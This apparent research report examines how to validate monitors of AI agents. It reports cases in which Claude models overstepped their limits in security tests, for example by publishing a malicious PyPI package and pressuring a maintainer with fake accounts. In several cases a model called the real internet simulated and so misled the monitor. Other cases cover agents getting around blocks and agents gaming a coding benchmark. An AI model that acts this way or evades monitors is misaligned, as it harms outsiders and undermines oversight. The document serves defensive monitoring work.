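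*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used in production and found that its measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on how the test transcripts were made. That range is wider than the gap between auto mode's real and synthetic results, so two companies' published miss rates can't be compared unless their test cases are similar.

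A perfect score can also be uninformative when the models resist nearly all the attacks without the monitor. In an independent test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks by hidden instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode. But only about 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without auto mode, or roughly two in 2,160 attempts if the same three models were tested. The test could therefore hardly show how much the monitor added.

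Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode, a language model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. The lower rate with auto mode is encouraging, but users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also leaves out every session that the safety systems did not flag. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

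## Monitors tested on real incidents at Anthropic

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that several of its Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security tests. It later ran its monitors over the transcripts to see which monitors would have raised an alarm. This kind of back-test uses misbehaviour that nobody designed to test monitors. But real incidents are scarce, and Anthropic found only four when it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts.

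### The four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside partner. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a secret piece of data (the flag). The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

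| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Lost contact with its target, broke into another organisation's system and read one person's data | It used up its token allowance |
| Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for the fictional one, which had nearly the same name, then downloaded user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
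| Internal research model | Attacked computers with network addresses near its target's and got into one of them | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |

The four incidents cover seven runs because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most serious. The model uploaded its package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The damage was limited because PyPI removed the package within an hour and the 15 systems apparently all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them.

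*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring had largely missed evaluations, especially those in outside partners' environments. The company watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Random samples are good for estimating how common something like hate speech is, but poor for finding a handful of events. If reviewers had read one transcript in ten, they would have had a 48% chance of reading none of the seven. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and was not discovered until August.

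### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic began reviewing its runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. The first review checked 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. The AI agents Anthropic used for the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and found the Opus 4.6 incident among them. A monitor with perfect recall would also have missed that incident, because it would not have been given the transcript.

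The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security. A quick scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

| | Transcripts | Share from the seven known runs |
|---|---|---|
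| Whole search | 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Passed to Claude | 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million |

The quick scan removed 98% of the transcripts but still left more than a million harmless ones for each real case. If Claude's review had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would be very good for a monitor of this kind, people would have had to read about 9,200 false alarms to find seven real cases. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 1,500 hours, and ten minutes is optimistic for runs in which the model was active for 10 to 34 hours.

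For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 1.3 million. By the rule of three, developers would need to run the monitor on nearly 4 million harmless transcripts without a false alarm to establish a rate that low.

Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that there were no others. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, finding all four would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. The four were unusually alike because they came from one partner's exercises. An incident that left no web address or similar trace would never have reached Claude.

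### What each monitor would have caught

Anthropic ran the back-test on the three incidents from its first review, but not on the Opus 4.6 incident. The table shows the share of each model's actions that three existing monitors would have flagged.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode | 66% | 7% | 55% |
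| Offline monitor | About 1% | Incident caught, no rate given | About 50% |
| Offline monitor without the chain of thought | About 50% | Nothing flagged | Not reported |

The cyber classifiers are filters that stop people from using Anthropic's public models for cyberattacks. A single flag ends the session, so they would have prevented all three incidents, and almost immediately, because the instructions describe an attack. Even when Anthropic tested them on the models' actions alone, they flagged many turns from before the models had reached the internet.

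The classifiers cannot distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one, because they detect hacking, and hacking was the task in these exercises. The misbehaviour was hacking the wrong target. Anthropic leaves the classifiers out of security tests because they flag so much. If they had stopped all 141,006 runs in the first review, about 1 in 23,500 stops would have been for a real incident.

Auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run, did well on two of the incidents. Its 17% miss rate on real overeager actions isn't comparable with these figures, because many actions in a long run are harmless. In a few replays, Mythos 5 often tried to get around a block, but it made only simple changes, and auto mode blocked the new attempts too. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company.

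After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to allow the action. If denials occurred at random, it would ask after about 7 actions on average at the denial rate for Mythos 5 and about 11 at the rate for Opus 4.7. At the internal model's rate, it would ask after about 3,100 actions, more than twice the length of the run. Real denials probably cluster, so auto mode might have asked sooner. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's rate was low because the run looked much like a normal exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block. Auto mode needs this exception to be usable for security work, but the exception probably let a real attack through here.

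The best result came from a classifier that Anthropic built after the incidents. It looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that it reliably catches these behaviours. This is useful if they happen again, but the developers already knew what to look for, so the result is poor evidence that the classifier would catch other kinds of failure. Even for a monitor designed in advance, catching three incidents out of three would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%.

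Anthropic's human reviewers made mistakes too. They dismissed some correct flags on faulty training environments as false positives, so the company kept using those environments longer than it should have.

### How the agent's reasoning misled the monitor

Anthropic's offline monitor, like OpenAI's, reads transcripts after the fact. It consists of Claude Opus 4.8 with a prompt, followed by a filter. It is mainly meant to catch catastrophic sabotage, but Anthropic also relies on it to catch unusually reckless actions.

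Anthropic concluded that this monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of the three. Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was simulated. The monitor accepted this claim, which would have meant that the malicious package could harm nobody. The monitor flagged about 1% of actions when the chain of thought was included, and about 50% when Anthropic showed it only the user's messages, the commands and their output.

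But removing the chain of thought would have made the monitor miss the internal research model's attack. The monitor caught it only because the chain of thought identified the harm. The commands and output alone may not have shown clearly that the computers belonged to somebody else.

That catch was also partly luck. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised a real company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had carried on without mentioning any harm, the monitor would probably have missed this incident too.

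Anthropic could run the monitor both with and without the chain of thought and respond if either version raised an alarm. That would have worked on these three incidents, but it would also raise the false alarms of both versions, and Anthropic has published no false-alarm rate for either on ordinary security exercises. Those exercises are mostly hacking commands, so a monitor that reads only commands might flag half the actions in harmless runs too.

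People made much the same mistake as the monitor. In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that it was working on a real system. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each command's output from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the system was real. A monitor that assesses each output separately might therefore be harder to mislead than one that also reads the agent's interpretation.

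Questioning the agent is less promising. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked Mythos 5 about possible harm, the model acknowledged it in 13% of answers. This rose to 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, tools that translate its internal activity into text suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence of hidden doubt.

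The Opus 4.6 incident would be a useful addition to the back-test. That model never called its surroundings simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. This is a different false premise that might mislead a monitor in the same way.

### Why the incidents are hard to restage

Three incidents are too few to measure a miss rate, so developers need more cases, and the obvious way to get them is to simulate similar situations. Anthropic built exercises on a realistic but fake internet that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. The rates for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%.

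In every harmful run, the model's output had described the setting as at least partly fake. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors.

These statements were correct, which makes the results hard to interpret, because two very different models could produce much the same transcript in a simulation. One might harm simulated people only because it has good evidence that they are simulated, and would behave well on the real internet. The other might call its targets simulated whenever harming them would help it finish a task.

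Such transcripts are also difficult to use for testing monitors. A monitor that lets an attack pass because the agent says nothing is real would be seriously wrong in the PyPI incident but arguably right in the simulation. A developer who labels the simulated attack as harmless would reward the monitor for believing the agent's claim, which is the serious mistake in the real case. Labelling the attack as misbehaviour avoids this, but the test may still be too easy or too hard if the simulated clues differ from real ones.

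Replaying part of a real transcript keeps more of the original evidence, but the model then continues from harmful actions already in the transcript, and small changes to the replay strongly affect what it does. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the most recent message, but in 40% if it came three turns earlier.

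The simulated rates are probably too high as well, because the model that ran the simulations was trying to elicit bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often real users give Claude an impossible task with unclear limits. Its pre-release tests had never combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a security exercise that had no permitted solution.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

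AISI had a similar incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026, although it had deliberately given the model internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused and that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

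In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI replayed the worst run with simulated responses. They edited the summary that Mythos 5 used as its memory of earlier work, adding up to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in each of 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25.

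A monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning would have had little evidence to use in many of these replays. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the agent neither acknowledged the harm nor rationalized it.

AISI also tested eight models on 100 simulated security exercises. Four of those models had been in Anthropic's simulation too, where the results were very different.

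| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Much of the gap may come from how each organization defines the event. Anthropic counts creating a fake identity as severely harmful, while AISI treats it as a step toward delivering the code. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of AISI's runs, which is much closer to Anthropic's 39%. Opus 4.8 also often ran out of space before finishing AISI's exercises.

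The newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 in both simulations, but they were also much better at recognising a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2% of AISI's runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. A model may behave better than it otherwise would if it recognises an alignment test, but worse if it recognises that the systems are fake. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it said that the responses to its commands were fabricated.

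AISI recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. One reason is that models also say this in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for the company's internal traffic. At that rate, a monitor that ignored every transcript in which the agent called its environment simulated would skip 76,000 out of 10 million real transcripts.

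METR is to review both organisations' incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. An outside review of the monitors would be especially valuable because Anthropic chose the cases, ran the back-test and judged the results itself.

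## How to validate a monitor of AI misbehaviour before relying on it

A company that relies on a monitor of its AI agents needs to know how many real cases of misbehaviour the monitor misses in ordinary traffic. No single test can measure this, because real cases are rare and nobody has labelled the transcripts the monitor let through. But the company can combine several partial tests, most of which hospitals, airports or social media companies already use.

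| Step | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Define the event and the unit counted | Whether reviewers agree on what counts | How often it happens |
| Run in silent mode | The number of alarms on real traffic | How staff and agents will react to live alarms |
| Set the threshold by review capacity | That people can read every alarm | That the monitor catches enough |
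| Review the alarms | Precision | Recall |
| Audit unflagged cases | An upper limit on misses | A tight limit, unless the sample is huge |
| Insert seeded positives | Recall on the kinds of case inserted | Recall on other kinds |
| Back-test on past incidents | Whether the monitor would have caught them, and how soon | Recall on incidents that nobody noticed |
| Test the reviewers | How many correct alarms people dismiss | How they would handle a kind of case they have never seen |
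| Fix triggers for revalidation | When old results stop applying | Whether an unnoticed change has already spoiled them |
| Extend reliance in stages | How the monitor performs while little depends on it | Performance on harms too rare to occur during a stage |

### Defining the event

AISI found that reviewers often can't tell what an agent intended, so a definition of misbehaviour is easier to apply if it refers to what the agent did. The company should write the definition down before anyone sees results, and have two people label the same transcripts separately. The sample needs plenty of borderline cases, because two people can agree on nearly all ordinary transcripts without agreeing on which ones show misbehaviour. If each person marks a different 1% as misbehaviour, they still agree on 98% of the sample.

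The unit of counting matters because an agent may try one forbidden command fifty times, or spread one attack over several runs. It makes sense to count incidents when measuring recall, since one alarm is enough to alert a person, but the company should count alarms when measuring workload.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses similar problems in its guidance for companies that plan to update AI medical devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the December 2024 text, which it reissued in August 2025, FDA asks how many clinicians judged each test case, what information they had, how the company combined their judgements and what it did with equivocal cases. A company that monitors AI agents could publish answers to the same questions.

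### Silent mode and the threshold

Running the monitor in silent mode on live traffic tests it on the real base rate and the real mix of easy and hard cases. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper includes this method, under the name "shadow deployment", among the ways to confirm a device's test results.

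Keeping alerts silent during testing matters less for a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards than for a sepsis alert, because reviewers can't change misbehaviour already on record. If a silent monitor finds a serious attack, the company can and should respond, and the case still counts as a correct alarm. But for a monitor that blocks actions, a silent test can't show whether an agent would give up after a block or look for a way around it.

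Suppose a company's agents produce 10 million transcripts a month and the monitor flags 0.1% of them. Reading those 10,000 alarms at five minutes each would take about 830 hours, which is full-time work for five or six reviewers. If the company had only 200 hours for review, it would have to raise the threshold until the monitor flagged about 2,400 transcripts a month. It can find that threshold by sorting the scores from the silent run. Keeping some reviewer time free is wise because alarm volumes can jump, as they did for sepsis alerts in early 2020.

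If the reviewers find that 40 of the 10,000 alarms are real, precision is 0.4% and finding each real case takes about 21 hours of reading. That time may be well spent if the cases are attempts to steal passwords, and wasted if they are exaggerated progress reports. The long-run average is also uncertain, since 40 real cases in one month is compatible with anywhere from 29 to 54 a month.

Reading only a sample of the alarms would make the estimated number of real cases much less certain. A random tenth would contain about four real cases, and finding four is consistent with anything from about 11 to 100 in the full set. Reading every alarm is therefore worthwhile during validation, even if the company later reads fewer.

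### What a random audit can show

The monitor left 9.99 million transcripts unflagged. Suppose auditors read a random 3,000 of them and find no misbehaviour. By the rule of three, as many as 1 in 1,000 unflagged transcripts could still contain misbehaviour, which is about 10,000 misses. The monitor caught 40 cases, so its recall could be as low as 40 out of 10,030, or 0.4%.

To establish that recall is at least R, the company has to rule out more than c × (1 − R) / R misses, where c is the number of real cases caught. If U is the number of unflagged transcripts, the number of audits needed, all without finding a miss, is about

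n = 3 × U × R / (c × (1 − R)).

| Recall to establish | Most misses allowed | Audits needed | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 9,990 | 3,000 | 250 |
| 10% | 360 | 83,000 | 6,900 |
| 50% | 40 | 750,000 | 62,000 |

The audit in the last row would take 35 people about a year. A good monitor could also fail the test. If its true recall were 80%, it would have missed 10 cases, and an audit of 750,000 transcripts would have a slightly more than 50% chance of finding at least one of them. If the audit found exactly one, the company could claim only that recall is at least 39%.

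These figures assume that auditors recognise every miss they read. If they recognise only half, they have to read twice as many transcripts to establish the same recall. A language model could read all 9.99 million transcripts, but any misbehaviour it failed to recognise would limit the recall the audit could establish.

### Cheaper audits and what they assume

Sampling by score can reduce the work. The highest-scoring 1% of unflagged transcripts, those just below the threshold, number about 100,000. If every miss is among them, auditing 7,500 of them without finding a miss is enough to show that recall is at least 50%. This takes about 625 hours, a hundredth of the time a random audit would take.

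The assumption that missed misbehaviour still scores fairly high is plausible for mild or borderline cases. It is dangerous when an agent misleads the monitor, because the transcript may then get a very low score. Mythos 5 misled the monitor in this way when it repeatedly wrote that the real internet was simulated.

A company can avoid the assumption by also sampling low-scoring transcripts and weighting the results, as social media companies do to measure prevalence. But if auditors read 3,000 of the 9.89 million lower-scoring transcripts, each miss they find represents about 3,300. The estimate is right on average but may be far off in any one month. Even if auditors find no misses in the 3,000 they read, the full group could still contain nearly 10,000. Sampling by score gives a better estimate of misses among borderline transcripts but can't rule out a large number among transcripts that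 score much lower.

Reviewers can also run a second monitor and read the transcripts on which the two disagree. Suppose the second monitor also flags 10,000 transcripts, including 2,000 that the first had flagged. Reviewers then spend about 670 hours reading the 8,000 new alarms and find 10 more real cases.

| Real cases | Second monitor flags | Second monitor doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor flags | 30 | 10 |
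| First monitor doesn't flag | 10 | Unknown |

The first monitor caught 30 of the 40 real cases that the second one flagged, so its estimated recall is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area from how many they catch twice.

This works only if the two monitors make their mistakes independently. If both missed another 50 cases because they were too subtle, the first monitor's real recall would be 40%, and the table would not show it. The FDA asks device makers whether errors in the reference standard are independent of the device's errors or positively correlated with them. Two language models that read the same chain of thought probably make many of the same mistakes. A second monitor that reads only commands and their output would be better, because Anthropic's back-test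 found that removing the chain of thought changed which incidents its monitor caught.

### Seeded positives and past incidents

Seeded positives are known harmful cases that the company inserts into live traffic, much as airports project fictional weapons onto X-ray images. If the monitor flags 54 of 60 seeded transcripts, its estimated recall on such cases is 90%, with a confidence interval of about 80% to 95%. A few dozen seeds can therefore give a much narrower range for recall than thousands of random audits, but only for misbehaviour that resembles the seeds.

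The most realistic examples to plant in a test are copies of real misbehaviour with the names and details changed, but these are scarce and include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed. Developers can also put an agent in an artificial environment that tempts it to misbehave and keep the runs in which it does. The agent chooses this behaviour itself, but it may misbehave in only 1 run in 100, and a realistic environment takes a lot of work to build.

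The easiest way to make seeds, or test examples of misbehaviour, is to instruct a model to misbehave and then delete the instruction from the transcript. Models that follow such instructions often write openly about what they are doing, or even mention the "side task" they were given, which makes the misbehaviour too easy to detect. Developers can have another model rewrite the reasoning to remove these giveaways, but the monitor is then tested on text that no agent produced in the course of its work. A company should report recall separately for each method of making seeds, because Griffin and colleagues found that the method can change the result a great deal.

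Staff must store each seed's identifying label outside the transcript, where neither the monitor nor the reviewers can read it. Staff also need a way to stop a seeded alarm before someone suspends a real user's account. Reusing the same seeds for months is a mistake, because developers will gradually adjust the monitor to catch them.

Past incidents are more realistic than any seeded example, but there are usually too few to measure recall, as in Anthropic's back-test. Developers should not test a monitor on incidents they used to design it.

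### Testing the reviewers

In the example, 99.6% of the alarms are false, and people reviewing such a queue start to miss the real ones. The company can measure how often this happens by tracking the seeds through the alarm queue. If the monitor flags 54 of 60 seeds and the reviewers confirm 43 of those, the recall of the whole system is 72%, compared with 90% for the monitor alone. The reviewers' count of 40 real alarms is then probably too low as well. If they recognise only 80% of real alarms, the queue contained about 50.

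The test slightly changes what it measures. Adding 54 flagged seeds to the queue raises the share of alarms that are real from 0.4% to about 0.9%, which may make reviewers more alert. Spreading the seeds over several months reduces this effect but delays the results.

A reviewer's correct verdict is useful only if somebody acts on it. A drill with a staged emergency can show how long it takes someone to stop the agent, including at night and at weekends.

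### When to validate again

Validation results describe one monitor, one set of agents and one kind of traffic. A company should decide in advance which changes will make it repeat the tests, because once a launch date is set, it will be tempting to call any change minor. The obvious triggers are:

- a new model behind the agents or the monitor
- a new prompt or threshold for the monitor
- new tools, new groups of users or much longer sessions
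- a new definition of the event
- a sudden change in the number of alarms, or a fall in recall on seeded cases

A monitor built on another company's model may change when that company updates the model. Arnold & Porter report that FDA asks in a discussion paper how medical device makers should detect and evaluate such updates. Running a fixed set of old transcripts through the monitor every day would reveal many of these updates, because the transcripts' scores would change.

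The FDA's guidance on planned changes has the most detailed rules of this kind. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass and the effects on safety. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. IMDRF (2026), an international forum of medical-device regulators, describes plans with the same three parts. Under the FDA's version, if a change fails its test and the cause lies in the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. The agency also asks whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version.

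One of the guidance's hypothetical examples closely resembles an AI monitor. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms have to fall significantly, while recall has to stay within a fixed margin of the original version's recall. Comparing each update with the original is a good precaution, because if each could lose two percentage points of recall relative to the previous one, five updates could lose ten points without any of them failing the test.

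In a variation of the example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must submit a new application before it can advertise this, because the plan had no tests for it. Similarly, a company that has validated a monitor for data leaks shouldn't assume that it also detects sabotage. In another example, a manufacturer has to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan, so it can't make the change under that plan. An AI company that redefined misbehaviour between two tests would have a similar problem, because it couldn't tell whether a difference in the results came from the monitor or the definition.

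### Detecting drift without labels

Between full validations, a company can look for signs that its monitor has become unreliable without labelling new cases. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, D3M, in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. Many slightly different classifiers can fit the same training data. D3M relies on the fact that they mostly agree on familiar cases and tend to disagree more on the kinds of case where the original classifier has become unreliable.

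D3M doesn't train all these classifiers separately. It trains one network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score for each class. Drawing from this distribution gives alternative predictions for every case. For a batch of familiar cases, D3M draws many sets of predictions and calculates for each set

disagreement rate = predictions that differ from the classifier's usual ones / cases in the batch.

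The method records the highest rate for each of many batches to learn the normal range. In use, it finds this maximum for each new batch and raises an alert if it is higher than, say, 90% of the normal values. It needs no labels for the new cases and no access to the training data.

The table shows how often D3M detected a change that had made a classifier worse, when the researchers allowed false alerts in up to 10% of normal batches.

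| Change | 10 cases per batch | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newly collected set of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

An older method, Detectron, did better in six of the nine comparisons, but it needs the training data and has to retrain models while in use. D3M's results on the heart-disease records also varied widely between runs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and note that larger batches make alerts more reliable but delay them.

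A monitor's alerts are useful only if they distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. One test of the monitoring method D3M used hospital records and a model that predicted death within 14 days. When the model was trained on data from before 2018, its accuracy hardly fell in later years. D3M rarely raised an alert, while some other methods reacted more often to the harmless changes. When the model was trained only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on other age groups, its accuracy fell substantially and D3M detected the change.

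D3M would suit a classifier that a company trains itself, such as an activation probe, but it can't be applied directly to a language model prompted to grade transcripts. It would also provide little information about misses. A batch of 50 ordinary transcripts almost never contains real misbehaviour, so an alert would mainly reflect changes in harmless traffic. And if the alternative classifiers all classify a new kind of misbehaviour as harmless, they won't disagree about it.

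### Extending reliance in stages

| Stage | What the monitor does | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Records its alarms | A manageable number of alarms and acceptable precision |
| Advisory | Sends alarms to reviewers, while all other safeguards stay in place | Good recall on varied seeds, including the reviewers' decisions |
| Blocking | Stops actions that an agent can easily retry | Few costly interruptions, and agents that don't get around blocks |
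| Replacing | Takes the place of another safeguard | Better recall than that safeguard, and low odds that the remaining ones fail together |

The last stage is the riskiest, because the remaining safeguards may fail together, as they did in Tempe. But the recall a monitor needs depends on what it replaces. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, so a classifier could miss many such commands and still do better than the testers.

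A company could also turn the blocking stage into a randomised trial by starting with randomly chosen teams.

In a discussion paper, the FDA rates the risk of software by how independently it acts and how much harm an error could cause, according to Arnold & Porter. This is a sensible way to decide how much evidence each use needs. The FDA also asks whether regulators could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. For AI agents, this trade is reasonable when mistakes can be reversed, as with edits to a backed-up file, but it would help little to discover a month later that an agent had copied a secret model to an outside server.

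### If the worst events have never happened

Critics could object that this procedure measures performance on ordinary misbehaviour, while the main reason to have a monitor may be to catch something that has never happened, such as an agent sabotaging safety research. An audit can put an upper bound on how common such events are in unflagged traffic, but recall is undefined if there are none to catch.

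Developers can partly validate a monitor for such an event by testing it on the steps the event would require. To steal a model, an agent might have to find login details, explore the network, move a large file and hide its tracks. Agents sometimes do these things for less sinister reasons, so there are real examples to test on. If a monitor caught each of four necessary steps half the time, independently, it would catch at least one in 94% of attempts. Its mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since an agent can reuse a good excuse from one step in the next. Recall on individual steps is still worth measuring, because a monitor that often misses single steps can have a much better chance of catching the whole attempt.

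People can also search for misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that compares groups of transcripts, such as those from different models on the same tasks. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, leaving out details specific to the task. The tool places similar summaries near each other on a map and highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others. A person then reads a few actions from each highlighted area and decides whether anything is wrong.

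The tool found a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. The original code was still in the project's version history, and some agents copied it from there. After the maintainers fixed the flaw, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50% to 19%, and those of four others fell by about 12 points each. A monitor might well have missed this. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using the same trick on another test, the model classified the agent's command as routine until they gave it a report describing the problem.

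Across three tests, a reviewer who followed the tool's suggestions would find the first clear case of misbehaviour within about four actions. Reading at random would take between 6 and 91 actions, so the tool cut the reading by a factor of 6 to 23. The absolute reduction is modest because misbehaviour was fairly common, at 1% to 2% of actions in two of the tests. The tool is more useful for putting similar actions side by side, where a person can recognise a pattern.

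Hodoscope is much less suited to finding the rarest events, such as a single catastrophic act, than to finding new patterns of behaviour in a new model. A single bad run may not form a visible cluster. Misbehaviour that is equally common in every group also won't stand out.

Adding newly discovered examples of cheating to a monitor's prompt can improve the monitor or make it worse. The researchers added six examples found with the tool to the prompts of four monitors. The AUC of the weakest, GPT-4o mini, rose from 0.62 to 0.68. For GPT-5.4 mini, the strongest, it fell from 0.97 to 0.93, and recall at a 5% false-alarm rate dropped from 86% to 58%. Perhaps the examples narrowed its detection too much to those particular tricks. A company that adds a new kind of misbehaviour to its monitor's prompt should therefore repeat the old tests too.

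These replies don't fully answer the objection. If there is no realistic evidence about a monitor's recall on some catastrophic event, the company should not make the monitor its only safeguard against that event.

### If seeded cases are unrealistic

Seeds may also fail to resemble the misbehaviour that matters. A company can check for obvious differences by giving reviewers a mixture of seeded and real cases and asking which are which. If the reviewers do much better than chance, the monitor may also be able to distinguish seeded cases from real ones, which is a good reason to discard the seeds. Seeds that pass this check may still be easier to detect than future misbehaviour.

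Even unrealistic seeds are useful for detecting faults. If recall on the same kind of seed suddenly falls from 90% to 40%, something has probably broken, such as the connection that sends tool outputs to the monitor. Steady recall is weaker evidence that the monitor still works, because real misbehaviour may have changed while the seeds have not.

### Cost and privacy

In the worked example, reviewers would need about 2,400 hours to read all the alarms, a random sample of 3,000 unflagged transcripts, 7,500 high-scoring ones and the second monitor's 8,000 new alarms. That is a month's work for 16 people, which is affordable for a company whose agents produce 10 million transcripts a month. The company would have to repeat the full review only after one of the triggers.

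A smaller company might prefer to audit 3,000 transcripts a month and pool the results. If it found no misses in a year and nothing else changed, it could claim recall of at least 4.6%. This is still a poor guarantee, and few AI companies go a year without changing their models. For most of them, seeds and a second monitor are a better use of limited time.

Privacy is the harder problem, because an audit requires people to read transcripts that nobody had reason to suspect. Companies can start with sessions from their own employees and from users who have agreed to be audited. They can also remove names and passwords, or have a language model read the transcripts first and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. Each of these measures weakens the evidence. Employees and volunteers may use agents differently from other customers, a deleted password may be the evidence of a leak, and a language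 model may miss the same cases as the monitor. Auditing fewer transcripts under strict access rules may be better than auditing many with much of their content removed.

### Existing rules and published results

Medical regulators are moving towards checks after release, but their rules are unfinished. In its request for comments, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), the FDA notes that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asks manufacturers and hospitals what they monitor and what prompts them to investigate further. In January 2025 the agency also published a draft on managing AI devices throughout their use, which it plans to finalise, according to MedTech Dive.

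FDA's 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, considers repeating benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of a device's output, and watching for drift. But the paper is explicitly neither guidance nor a change of policy. It drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

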